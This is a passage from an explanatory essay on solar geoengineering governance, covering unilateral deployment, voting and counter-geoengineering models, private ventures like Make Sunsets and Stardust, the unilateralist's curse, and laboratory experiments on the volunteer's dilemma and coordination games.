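Weitzman proposes that countries vote on the amount of cooling instead. In his model, a country's loss is proportional to the gap between the actual cooling and the amount it prefers, rather than to the square of that gap, and a degree too much is worse than a degree too little. If overshooting is three times as bad, the best rule is to require three-quarters of the votes to increase cooling and one-quarter to reduce it. Countries don't have to agree on how to share costs, which usually stalls climate talks.

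But with three countries of equal population, a three-quarters majority requires all three, so A could veto any cooling. Zero cooling is the best outcome by Weitzman's measure but far from the best in the table. The right voting rule therefore depends on how much more countries fear overshooting than undershooting, and they may not agree on that. Weitzman admits that the proposal is almost surely naive, because international votes that bind the losers have very few precedents.

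### Why going alone may be harder than it looks

US intelligence agencies warned in a 2021 estimate of an "increasing chance" that countries would test and deploy solar geoengineering unilaterally (The Wire China, 2022). Many researchers think the free driver model overstates how easily a country could do this. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) describes research concluding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

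Legal Planet's *Don't Believe Everything That You Read* (2018) pointed out, in response to Smith and Wagner, that a program would have expenses beyond deployment. Smith and Wagner had themselves noted that their figures leave out monitoring. Their rough guess is that monitoring would cost about $3 billion a year, which would more than double their average annual cost.

Retaliation by other countries could harm the acting state much more than the cost of deployment. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment*, by the political scientist Joshua Horton, lists trade and financial sanctions, diplomatic isolation and possibly military strikes. The state would suffer these at once, while the benefits of cooling would take years to arrive and the whole world would share them. Horton concludes that a rational government is unlikely to act without partners.

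The flights would be easy to detect and hard to defend. By year 15 of Smith and Wagner's programme, each of four bases would handle 41 flights a day. The bases lie at about 15 and 30 degrees north and south. No single country stretches from 30 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Houston, to 30 degrees south, roughly that of northern Uruguay, so an opponent might stop the programme by pressuring the governments that host the bases. A state could fly everything from one equatorial island instead, but the longer flights would roughly double the cost.

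Few states could build the aircraft fleet needed for stratospheric aerosol injection. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) count ten with the aerospace industry for a programme that reaches 1°C of cooling by 2050: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, Britain, France and Germany. Aerospace companies depend so heavily on their governments that they would be very unlikely to build the aircraft against official wishes.

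Horton and colleagues think only two of the ten, the United States and China, could persist against strong opposition. India is their example of a state that could not. Its drug industry relies on ingredients from China, its armed forces rely on Russian equipment, and its digital systems are vulnerable to cyberattack. If both superpowers objected to an Indian programme, they could punish India severely without an armed attack.

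The Cold War offers some evidence that a superpower can ignore its rival's objections, while smaller powers eventually give way. In 1963 the American military put a belt of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The Soviet Union had threatened to destroy the belt but only complained to the UN. That same year, both superpowers backed the test ban treaty. France and China never joined it, but they too eventually stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

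### How strong are these barriers?

France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1974, 11 years after the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and China did so until 1980, 17 years after it. American technical help seems to have made it easier for both to stop. A geoengineering programme that lasted 17 years could change the climate considerably.

The barriers also depend on how ambitious the programme is. Near the poles the stratosphere begins as low as 7 kilometres, which modified airliners could reach. SRM360 estimates that a fleet over the Arctic could cool the world by 0.1°C for a few billion dollars a year, after at least a decade of preparation. That is a small effect, and the particles would fall out sooner than those released higher up. But a state willing to accept shifts in tropical rainfall could operate close to home, without bases in the other hemisphere.

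Smith and Wagner thought that dozens of countries had the money and expertise for solar geoengineering, and counted about 50 with military budgets above $3 billion. Military budgets indicate which countries could pay for a small programme. Smith later helped narrow the list to ten countries that could build the aircraft for a large programme on their own. A rich state without an aerospace industry might still buy the aircraft if a capable government allowed the sale.

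Sanctions could also suffer from free riding. A country that welcomed the cooling, or sold a lot to the state responsible, might leave others to impose them. Termination shock makes a long-running programme harder to oppose. Forcing a state to stop after one year would cause little warming, but after 30 years it could be worse for the opponents than letting the flights continue. Opponents would therefore have to act early, when the harm was still hard to prove.

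If only the United States and China can persist, the danger is smaller but remains, because either could still be a free driver. Horton and colleagues say nobody can know in advance how a dispute between the two countries would end, and warn that it could add to existing tensions and help set off a war.

### Clubs that keep others out

Several states might join forces to withstand this pressure. In *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation* (2013), Katharine Ricke, Juan Moreno-Cruz and Ken Caldeira used climate model results to simulate a game in which regions form a coalition and choose the temperature. The members wanted a coalition just large enough to act, because each extra member with different preferences would shift the temperature away from the one they wanted.

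Suppose that B and C now want 1.4°C and 1.6°C of cooling, while A still wants none, and that any two countries can overrule the third. B and C settle on 1.5°C, which gives each of them a loss of only 0.01 and A a loss of 2.25. If they let A join and all three agree on the average of 1°C, A's loss falls to 1 and the total falls from 2.27 to 1.52, but B's loss rises to 0.16 and C's to 0.36. Admitting A would therefore be better for the three countries together but worse for both B and C.

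Members of the ozone treaty needed other countries to join and cut their own CFCs, but with geoengineering, B and C can produce all the cooling they want without A's help, so A has nothing to offer except its consent. If excluded, A could still retaliate with sanctions or sabotage, which gives a club some reason to include its strongest opponents. Weak countries have no such leverage, even if they would suffer most from a change in rainfall.

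### Undoing the cooling

Weitzman assumed that countries could not easily reverse one another's cooling. If they could, C would no longer decide alone. *Counter-geoengineering* means deliberately cancelling the effect of solar geoengineering, for example by releasing a short-lived but powerful greenhouse gas. No state has developed a way to do this on a large scale.

In *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (2019), Daniel Heyen, Joshua Horton and Juan Moreno-Cruz analysed what happens when countries can counteract another state's cooling. They found that this threat prevents the "free driver", the country that wants the most cooling, from imposing its preferred temperature, but that the result isn't always better. Countries may cool and warm the planet against each other, agree to a moratorium on both, or agree on a shared level of cooling, depending largely on how much their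 preferred temperatures differ.

A simplified version has only A, which wants no cooling, and C, which still wants 1.5°C. As before, each loses the square of the gap between the actual cooling and the cooling it wants. Each also loses half the square of the number of degrees of cooling or warming it produces itself. Because of this added loss, C stops at 1°C even without opposition.

| Outcome | Net cooling | A's loss | C's loss | Total |
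|---|---|---|---|---|
| C acts and A cannot respond | 1.0°C | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Clash | 0.6°C | 1.08 | 2.43 | 3.51 |
| Moratorium | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Agreed cooling | 0.6°C | 0.36 | 0.99 | 1.35 |

In the clash, C produces 1.8°C of cooling and A produces 1.2°C of warming. Each is doing the best it can given what the other does, but the result is 0.6°C of net cooling at 13 times what it would have cost them by agreement. Both would prefer either agreement to the clash, so they have a strong reason to negotiate, although A would push for the moratorium and C for agreed cooling.

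The threat works only if C believes A would carry it out, and a government might misjudge this. A clash would also make the global temperature unstable. If A's warming gas ran out before C could reduce its flights, the world could cool by more than a degree, and if C's fleet stopped first, the temperature would rise suddenly.

### International talks and national positions in 2026

No treaty specifically regulates stratospheric aerosol injection. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called on governments to avoid geoengineering that might harm biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for it, with an exception for small studies. That decision isn't legally binding, and the United States isn't a party to the convention. In 2024 Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly to set up an expert group on solar geoengineering. Several African states wanted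 an agreement not to use the technology at all, and the assembly adopted no resolution on it.

The UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, did not settle the wider question of emissions either. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports that it closed in November 2026 without agreeing on its main decision. The same article presents a legal study which finds that international law, particularly the duty of precaution, points towards not using solar geoengineering. Other lawyers disagree, including Jesse Reynolds, who argued in 2021 that the technology could be consistent with international law.

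A campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement calls on governments to rule out deployment. Its critics want more research and fear that a ban would leave countries unprepared if warming became severe. The example of A, B and C also suggests that the free driver, as the country that most wants cooling, has the least reason to sign, and a ban it had not signed would not stop it.

National positions vary widely:

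- **United States.** Tennessee and Florida have banned deployment, and legislators have proposed more than 40 such bans across the country, some of them inspired by the conspiracy theory that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals. A state ban would probably not bind the federal government.
- **Britain.** A government research agency is spending £57 million on solar geoengineering projects, including a few small outdoor experiments.
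- **European Union.** The European Commission's scientific advisers recommended a moratorium on deployment in 2024. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) offers European officials four scenarios set in 2036 for testing how they would respond to pressure to use aerosols.

Kelkar reports in *Weather sovereignty* (2026) that Washington and Beijing are beginning to treat changes to the atmosphere as a matter of national security. In *Planetary Power* (2026), Lazard sees states and companies increasingly pursuing solar geoengineering for strategic advantage while regulation lags behind. This is a bad sign for the US-China talks that Horton and colleagues recommend. Private companies make coordination harder because they can begin small releases before governments have agreed on any rules.

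Even governments that wanted to cooperate would need a way to check on each other. Aerosols from different countries mix within weeks, and a country that suffers a drought may blame the programme even if it was not responsible. Yahav and colleagues suggest judging compliance by how much sunlight the particle layer reflects instead of by weather damage. Any well-equipped state could work out the reflection from its own measurements. They also propose adding a chemical signature to each batch of particles so that inspectors could trace it to a factory. These measures would make cheating easier to detect, but they would not help countries choose a temperature. A country hit by drought might also reject a rule that denied it any claim as long as the operator had kept to the agreed level of reflection. The signatures require manufactured particles like the ones Stardust is developing, so inspectors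 could not use them to trace ordinary sulphur dioxide.

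## Private climate interventions: ocean iron, Make Sunsets and Stardust

Cooling the planet noticeably would cost billions of dollars a year, far more than a small company can spend. A few private ventures have tried to change the climate anyway, or plan to. None has measurably affected global temperature, but they are real examples of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of many actors able to act alone decides for everyone.

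### Iron off British Columbia

In July 2012 Russ George, an American businessman, spread 100 tons of iron sulphate in the Pacific from a ship near British Columbia. It was the largest known geoengineering experiment at the time, according to Skibba's *How One Company Wants to Make Geoengineering Profitable*. Iron is scarce in that part of the ocean, so adding it can help algae grow, and algae take up carbon dioxide as they grow. Most of the carbon returns to the air when animals eat the algae or the algae rot near the surface. Only the part that sinks into deep water stays out of the atmosphere for long, and nobody has shown that George's release stored a meaningful amount.

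Old Massett, a Haida village, paid about C$2.5 million for the project in the hope that the algae would help its salmon recover. George also hoped to sell carbon credits. Four years earlier, the members of the London Convention and London Protocol, which regulate dumping at sea, had agreed that countries should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate research. Canada is a member of both, and its environment officers searched the project's offices in 2013. That year the protocol's members adopted binding rules on marine geoengineering, but by 2025 too few had ratified them for the rules to take effect. In 2025 the members repeated their call for caution, according to Geoengineering News' *Solar Geoengineering in 2025* (2026).

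### Make Sunsets' balloons

Luke Iseman got the idea of releasing sulphur into the stratosphere from a science-fiction book. Freethink's *The startup using balloons to cool the planet* reports that he began with a couple of hundred dollars' worth of balloons, a tank of helium and some sulphur powder. In 2022 he launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Baja California without the Mexican government's permission. His company, Make Sunsets, sells "cooling credits". It claims that each gram of sulphur dioxide offsets the warming from a ton of carbon dioxide for a year, according to Green Prophet's *Make Sunsets is launching geo-engineered cooling credits with VC money*.

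In January 2023 Mexico announced a ban on geoengineering, and Make Sunsets halted its work there but continued in the United States, as de la Garza reports in *Why a Startup's Controversial Experiments to Cool the Earth Are on Pause* (2023). After the company had launched more than 120 balloons, the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its activities. According to Poulin, the company replied that it had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide in total, which is less than a kilogram per balloon. It was still launching balloons in February 2026.

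If 12 million tonnes a year would cool the Earth by 1°C, 0.1 tons would cool it by about a hundred-millionth of a degree. A single flight of the aircraft that Smith and Wagner described would deliver 500 times as much. Even if the company's claim about its credits is correct, all its balloons offset about 80 seconds of the world's current fossil fuel emissions, and only for a year.

Make Sunsets' business is small too. By 2024 it had raised more than $1.2 million from venture capital firms, according to Michigan Public (2024). Green Prophet reports that in one month it earned $9,414 and spent about $40,000. In December 2026 it had enough cash for another 13 months, Kloosterman reports in *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026).

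Make Sunsets was far too small to change the climate alone, but it provoked Mexico into announcing a ban on geoengineering that applied to every researcher, including those who had asked for permission. Most researchers oppose the balloon flights, according to Poulin, because they think the flights discredit more responsible work.

### Stardust's particles

Three physicists founded Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, in 2023. It has raised $75 million, including $60 million in an October 2025 round led by the investment firm Lowercarbon Capital, according to Young's *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). Stardust wants governments to pay it to make, spread and monitor reflective particles. Its founders estimate that about 2 million tons would stop further warming, Meyer reports in *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*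 (2025).

Stardust cannot afford to do this alone. Its $75 million is about 2 percent of what Smith and Wagner estimated it would cost just to develop the aircraft and prepare for a modest programme.

Hiar and Mathiesen's *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* (2025) reported that Stardust planned to begin outdoor tests in April 2026. A modified plane would fly 18 kilometres up, draw in stratospheric air and mix it with particles on board, releasing essentially none of them. That April the company published a voluntary code of conduct, and in May it revealed that the particles were made of silica. It is unclear whether any of the planned tests took place. SRM360's *Stardust* cites later reporting that the company has no current plans for outdoor tests, and Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, told DW that there would be none for now.

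Stardust had already done some outdoor work at low altitude, which it describes as checks of measuring equipment with ordinary materials, such as the white smoke used in air shows. None of the work it has disclosed would have cooled the Earth.

In late 2026 Stardust still presented itself as a developer of options for governments. It had hired a Washington lobbying firm to seek regulation and possible federal contracts. In December, Kushnir and three others, including Stardust co-founder Amyad Spector, noted in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026) that the world had not decided whether to use the technology. They proposed using engineered particles to develop the measurements that any decision would require.

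### How the unilateralist's curse works

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013 working paper; journal article 2016) shows how a group of well-meaning actors can take harmful steps too often. Suppose a step would do more harm than good, and each of N actors can take it alone. They all want what is best for everyone, but none knows the step's true value, V. Each estimates it as V + d, where d is a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero.

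Let p be the chance that one actor wrongly approves the step. If the errors are independent, the chance that all N actors hold back is (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each actor has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving, the group's chance rises quickly with its size:

| Actors able to act | Chance that someone takes the harmful step |
|---|---|
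| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 15 | 54% |
| 45 | 90% |

With 15 actors, the step is more likely to happen than not, even though each judges it correctly 95 percent of the time. The average of their estimates would probably be below zero, but the step happens if the highest estimate is above zero. Auctions have a similar problem, the *winner's curse*, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

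The danger is greatest for moderately harmful steps, because they are easy to mistake for good ones. If the harm is as large as the typical error in estimating it, each actor has a 16 percent chance of wrongly approving the step. With four actors, the chance that at least one approves is about 50 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. Austin expected the rabbits to do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

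### The principle of conformity

To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*: actors who could each take a step alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias towards action. In the example with 15 actors, each would have to cut its chance of wrongly approving from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 290 to bring the group's chance down to 1 in 20.

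The simplest way to apply the principle is to talk first, since sharing evidence may settle the disagreement. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik to discuss deliberate climate intervention. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Discussion is also difficult when actors hide what they are doing. Before May 2026, scientists who wanted to study Stardust's technology had to sign nondisclosure agreements, according to Hiar's *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (2026).

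An actor can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone, by asking what the step is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it. A careful bidder does something similar by offering less than they think the item is worth. In one version of the model, a sole actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero, but if four actors could take the step, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above zero by at least the size of a typical error. Iseman told Freethink that he had wondered, "Why has no one done this? What am I missing here?" He was right to ask, because other people's restraint is some evidence against a step, although they may have lacked the money or the interest.

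Actors could also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by following an existing law or custom or by holding a majority vote. If they cannot communicate, each could act only if it expects a majority would approve. If 15 actors each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving, and their errors are independent, the chance that a majority of at least eight wrongly approves is less than one in five million.

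The result of a vote depends on who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues mainly consider votes among the actors able to take the step, but they acknowledge that this leaves out others the step would affect. It also leaves out anyone who never developed the ability because they thought the step was a bad idea, so a vote among companies with particles ready to release would exclude most of the doubters.

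National laws may not be enough either, because the country that most favours a step is the most likely to allow it. Make Sunsets stopped in Mexico and continued in the United States. Stardust's leaders have consistently said that they would allow its technology to be used only if a national government judged it safe and necessary, according to Hiar's *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (2026). This prevents the company from deciding alone, but the technology could still be used if one overoptimistic government approved it. If ten governments could act and each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly approving, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be about 40 percent. A company that sold to any willing government could also increase the number able to act. Yedvab told Meyer that he would prefer a coalition of governments, but Stardust's principles do not specify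 how many would have to agree.

### When one actor can block a good step

The same arithmetic applies when a good step needs everyone's consent. If each of 15 actors has a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 54 percent chance that at least one will block the step. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only after every signatory ratifies it. They also mention the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused.

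Polio eradication has suffered from this problem. In 2003 leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano suspended vaccination because of false rumours about the vaccine. The virus later spread from Nigeria to more than a dozen countries.

Requiring every government's consent would make reckless geoengineering less likely, but it would also let one mistaken government block cooling that nearly all the others needed. Research can face similar obstacles. In 2024 Harvard abandoned SCoPEx, a plan to study tiny quantities of particles in the stratosphere, after years of dispute over governance and consent. If the experiment was worth doing, this was a case of too little action. A majority vote offers some protection against both reckless action and too little action.

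### Do institutions already solve the problem?

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks society often manages the problem without asking individuals to hold back. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on for further testing, even if it may have side effects, because later trials are designed to find them. Entrepreneurs can pursue ideas that most people think will fail, since society benefits from the few that succeed. Armstrong also thinks it very unlikely that one city would start a major geoengineering project against the rest of the world's wishes, because international negotiations would intervene.

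Armstrong says the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. His examples include research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, and lead in petrol, which governments in the 1920s were badly equipped to regulate. He puts future AI in all three categories.

The private climate ventures support part of this argument. Mexico reacted after a handful of balloon flights, long before they could have affected the climate. Existing international guidance did not prevent the iron release, and Canada investigated only after the iron was in the sea. Institutions that respond afterwards can be good enough when the first attempt is small and does little damage, but they offer much less protection against a virus that escapes from a laboratory.

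### Has acting alone usually been good?

A different objection is that history seems to favour people who defied the majority. The 2013 paper acknowledges that its principle might have required Galileo to stop promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that lone action does far more good than harm in most areas. It gives these examples:

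- **Stanislav Petrov**, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.
- **Oskar Schindler**, a German factory owner who saved about 1,200 Jews from the Nazis.
- **Ignaz Semmelweis**, a doctor who made colleagues disinfect their hands and sharply reduced deaths among new mothers.
- **Harriet Tubman**, who escaped slavery and returned to lead others to freedom.

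Most of these examples differ from the model in important ways. Schindler and Tubman opposed people who were not trying to serve the common good. Petrov held back a warning instead of taking a risky step, and a mistaken nuclear strike would have been far worse than a delay. Semmelweis is a stronger example, because the doctors who disagreed with him also wanted their patients to live. But he could test his method in one clinic and stop if it failed, whereas nobody can test large-scale cooling on one country.

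Bostrom and colleagues suggest that lone successes may be easier to remember than lone failures. They also accept that the curse could have been useful in the past if it offset excessive deference to authority. Where such deference is still strong, discouraging lone action could make things worse. The LessWrong essay argues that deference remains strong almost everywhere, because dissenters still risk losing money, jobs and friends.

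The hardest case for the principle is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions in Vietnam. Most officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a vote including the public might have gone the other way. This seems reasonable to me, but it makes the principle harder to apply, because an actor who expects to lose one vote can imagine a different electorate that would approve.

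### Companies with investors

The actors in the model care only about the common good, but a company also has to earn money for its investors. David Keith, a geoengineering researcher at the University of Chicago, told Meyer that companies tend to overstate the benefits of what they sell and understate the risks. In SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*, the climate scientist Daniele Visioni says Stardust is overconfident because it needs to justify its funding. A 2023 Stardust presentation to investors forecast about $1.5 billion a year in revenue from full deployment, possibly as early as 2035. Stardust has said the presentation no longer reflects its thinking.

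Even a moderate bias makes the curse much stronger. Suppose financial pressure raises every company's estimate by half the size of a typical error. If errors follow a bell curve, each company's chance of wrongly approving rises from 5 percent to about 13 percent. The chance that at least one of 15 goes ahead rises from 54 percent to about 87 percent.

The errors are unlikely to be independent either, because companies in the same field read the same research and often approach the same investors. If the 15 actors form five groups whose members always agree, the chance that at least one actor wrongly acts falls from 54 to 23 percent. But shared errors make voting less useful. If all 15 make the same mistakes, a majority would approve the harmful step 5 percent of the time, as often as a single actor would.

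A company's business model also affects whether it will act alone. Make Sunsets sells credits for the gas it releases, so it has a reason to keep launching balloons. Stardust needs a government to hire it, and analysts told Hiar that it would probably also need at least the tacit acceptance of the United States and China. Stardust therefore has more reason to lobby than to release particles on its own.

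But Stardust's investors may not be willing to wait for a broad agreement. The economist Gernot Wagner warns in Temple's *How one controversial startup hopes to cool the planet* that venture capital could "drive the timelines". A company under that pressure might turn to whichever government was easiest to persuade, and that government might rely on the company's own evidence that the particles were safe. Shuchi Talati, who heads a nonprofit that works on solar geoengineering governance, told Hiar that Stardust cannot set its own safety standards and then certify that it meets them. Her organisation is working with the American Geophysical Union and other groups on standards for the whole field.

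## Laboratory games in which one player can act for everyone

In laboratory games, researchers pay people, usually students, to play a simplified version of the problem. They can change one condition, such as the number of players, the cost of acting or the order of moves, and hold the rest fixed, which they can't do with real negotiations like those on ozone.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the *volunteer's dilemma* in 1985. Each of N players receives a benefit b if at least one of them acts. Acting costs c, which is less than b, so each player would act if nobody else were going to, but would prefer that someone else did. During a power cut, for example, every household wants somebody to phone the electricity company.

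Ideally exactly one player acts, but identical players who cannot talk have no way to agree on which one. Each can only act with some probability. Let q be the chance that a player does nothing. A player who acts gets b − c for certain. A player who does nothing gets b unless the other N − 1 players also do nothing. In equilibrium the two choices must be equally good, or everyone would switch to the better one:

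b − c = b(1 − qᴺ⁻¹)

Solving for q gives

q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The chance that nobody acts is qᴺ, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If acting costs a tenth of the benefit, the results are:

| Players | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 6% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |

Adding possible helpers makes help less likely. Acting and doing nothing are equally good for a player only when there is a 10 percent chance that all the *other* players will do nothing. As the group grows, each player becomes less likely to act, which keeps this chance at 10 percent. The whole group fails when the remaining player also does nothing. In a large group that player almost certainly will do nothing, so the group's chance of failure rises toward 10 percent. *Let George Do It* connects the game to Olson's claim that larger groups are less likely to obtain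 even a minimal amount of a shared good.

### What happens as groups grow

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested these predictions over 20 rounds with groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 players. Each player received $1 if somebody volunteered and $0.20 if nobody did. Volunteering cost $0.20, a quarter of what a player gained from having a volunteer. In theory, the chance of no volunteer should have risen from about 6 percent in pairs to 22 percent in groups of 12. Players did volunteer less often in larger groups, but larger groups were less likely to end up without a volunteer.

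Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which players sometimes choose the worse option, especially when the two are nearly equal. Such mistakes move each player's chance of volunteering towards 50 percent. In a group of 12, theory predicts that each player volunteers only 12 percent of the time, so mistakes mostly add volunteers, and the group needs only one. The book chapter *Application* fits the same model to their data and gets volunteering rates of 67 percent in pairs and 20 percent in groups of 12. At those rates, no one volunteers in 11 percent of pairs and 7 percent of groups of 12.

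Kopányi-Peuker (2018) tested much larger groups in *Yes, I’ll do it*. In Amsterdam and Valencia, 648 people played a single round in which the benefit was €10 and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. A third of the three-person groups had no volunteer when the cost was €5, and 59 percent had none when it was €8. Every group of 15 or more had at least one. In a group of 103 with the €5 cost, the theoretical chance that nobody would volunteer was roughly even, but about 22 people did, at a total cost of about €110, when one volunteer at €5 would have been enough.

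Only four of the groups had more than 15 members, so their perfect record is weak evidence on its own. But *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) describes the same pattern across experiments. Individuals usually volunteer less as groups grow, but groups usually don't fail more often. The extra volunteers mostly waste money in these games. If the task were deflecting an asteroid, they could also interfere with each other.

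Players can also wait to see whether someone else acts. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which three-person groups needed one member to invest within two minutes. About 84 percent of the groups succeeded, but in two-thirds of those the investment came at the last moment. These players lost nothing by waiting as long as somebody invested in time, whereas every year of delay makes an asteroid harder for states to deflect.

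### When one player is better placed to act

Countries seldom have equal costs, and when costs differ, the equilibrium formula strangely implies that the player with the higher cost acts more often. Suppose each of two players gains 50 if either acts, and acting costs the strong player 25 and the weak player 35. The strong player is indifferent between acting and doing nothing only if the weak player does nothing half the time, and the weak player is indifferent only if the strong player does nothing 70 percent of the time. The weak player therefore acts 50 percent of the time and the strong player 30 percent. In another, more sensible equilibrium, the strong player always acts and the weak player never does.

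In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) tested how the cost of acting affects who acts, using 252 students in Zurich who earned about 38 Swiss francs each. One player could steal 50 units from each of the others, and any victim could pay to recover everybody's money. In the 15 main rounds, victims with equal costs acted 47 percent of the time when there were two of them and 24 percent when there were five. When one victim had a lower cost, that victim acted 88 percent of the time in the smaller groups and 73 percent in the larger ones, while the others almost never acted. In the last five rounds, the low-cost victim's rate in the larger groups reached 84 percent, perhaps because players needed time to notice who had the lowest cost.

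A group is also more likely to succeed when one player can clearly act at a lower cost than the others. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) reports results from the same game with three victims. At least one victim acted in 81 percent of thefts when one had a lower cost, compared with 73 percent when all had equal costs. In another version, acting cost every victim more than it recovered, so by the cost test nobody should have acted. At least one victim still acted in 60 percent of thefts when one had a lower cost and in 44 percent when costs were equal. Diekmann and Przepiorka attribute this to a desire to punish the thief, a motive that is absent when the threat is an asteroid or a virus.

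Olson's privileged group depends on unequal stakes rather than unequal costs. In theory the two are interchangeable, because only the ratio of cost to benefit (c/b) matters. But Diekmann and Przepiorka noted in 2015 that nobody had tested whether a larger stake singles out a player as a lower cost does.

If several players are equally well placed to act, they face a volunteer's dilemma among themselves. Healy and Pate (2018), in *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer’s dilemma experiment*, had 144 students play 24 rounds for a benefit of $1, where volunteering cost a player either $0.20 or $0.60. In pairs with one low-cost and one high-cost player, the low-cost player volunteered 92 percent of the time. In groups of six with three of each, the low-cost players volunteered only 53 percent of the time.

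Healy and Pate also tried hiding the other players' costs. Individuals then volunteered 46.5 percent of the time instead of 37.5 percent, but groups ended up with no volunteer slightly more often. Because players could not see whose cost was lowest, several volunteered in some rounds and none did in others. States that conceal what they can do may create the same problem.

### Best-shot games: the advantage of moving first

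In the volunteer's dilemma all the players decide at once, but in some sessions of Harrison and Hirshleifer's best-shot experiment, one of two players chose first and the other saw the choice. Each could buy units of a shared good, and only the larger purchase counted. The first unit was worth $1.00 to each player, the second $0.95, the third $0.90 and so on, while every unit cost its buyer $0.82.

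A player who has to supply the good alone earns the most by buying four units, which cost $3.28 and are worth $3.70 to each player. If the first mover buys nothing and the second mover then buys four units, the first mover earns $3.70 and the second earns $0.42.

Harrison and Hirshleifer did not tell players what their partners could earn. In *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy* (1992), Prasnikar and Roth report a version in which both players knew all the payoffs. Over ten rounds, first movers learned to buy nothing, and second movers mostly supplied the good anyway.

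People don't always accept such a lopsided result. Prasnikar and Roth also ran the ultimatum game. In it, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Proposers kept offering far more than the minimum because responders turned down low offers.

Having players move in a fixed order largely solves the problem of everyone waiting for someone else to act, but it gives an advantage to whoever can commit first to doing nothing. For example, a country that openly lets its asteroid programme lapse makes it harder for another capable country to wait.

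### Weakest-link games: failure without free riding

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied seven groups of 14 to 16 students. In each of ten rounds, every student chose an effort level from 1 to 7. A student's pay in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. As with other weakest-link goods, nobody could gain by free riding once the group had settled on 7.

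Almost a third of the students chose an effort of 7 in the first round, and only 2 percent chose 1. The lowest effort in every group had reached 1 by the fourth round and stayed there. By the tenth round, 72 percent of the students chose 1.

The students had good reason to be cautious. Choosing 1 guaranteed $0.70, while choosing 7 paid $0.10 if even one other person chose 1. If the others choose either 1 or 7, choosing 7 pays more on average only when the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. With 14 others who are each 95 percent likely to choose 7, that chance is 49 percent. With one such partner it is 95 percent, and most of the fixed pairs in the experiment reached 7.

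The students failed because they doubted one another, since none of them had a reason to want a low minimum. Eradicating a disease is harder in one respect, because the last infected country may have little to gain from eliminating its remaining cases. But health ministries can see one another's case counts and help a country that falls behind, which makes eradication easier than the game, where the students learned only the group's minimum and could not help anyone.

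In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) found that some groups that began as pairs and slowly grew to 12 kept their effort above the minimum, provided that newcomers had seen the earlier rounds. In groups that started at full size, effort fell to the minimum.

### Geoengineering games

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested the free driver prediction that whoever wants the most cooling sets the level for everyone. Students at the University of Bologna played in teams of two, with 10 rounds in groups of two teams and then 15 rounds in groups of six teams. They earned about €20 each. The instructions never mentioned the climate, so opinions about geoengineering could not affect their choices.

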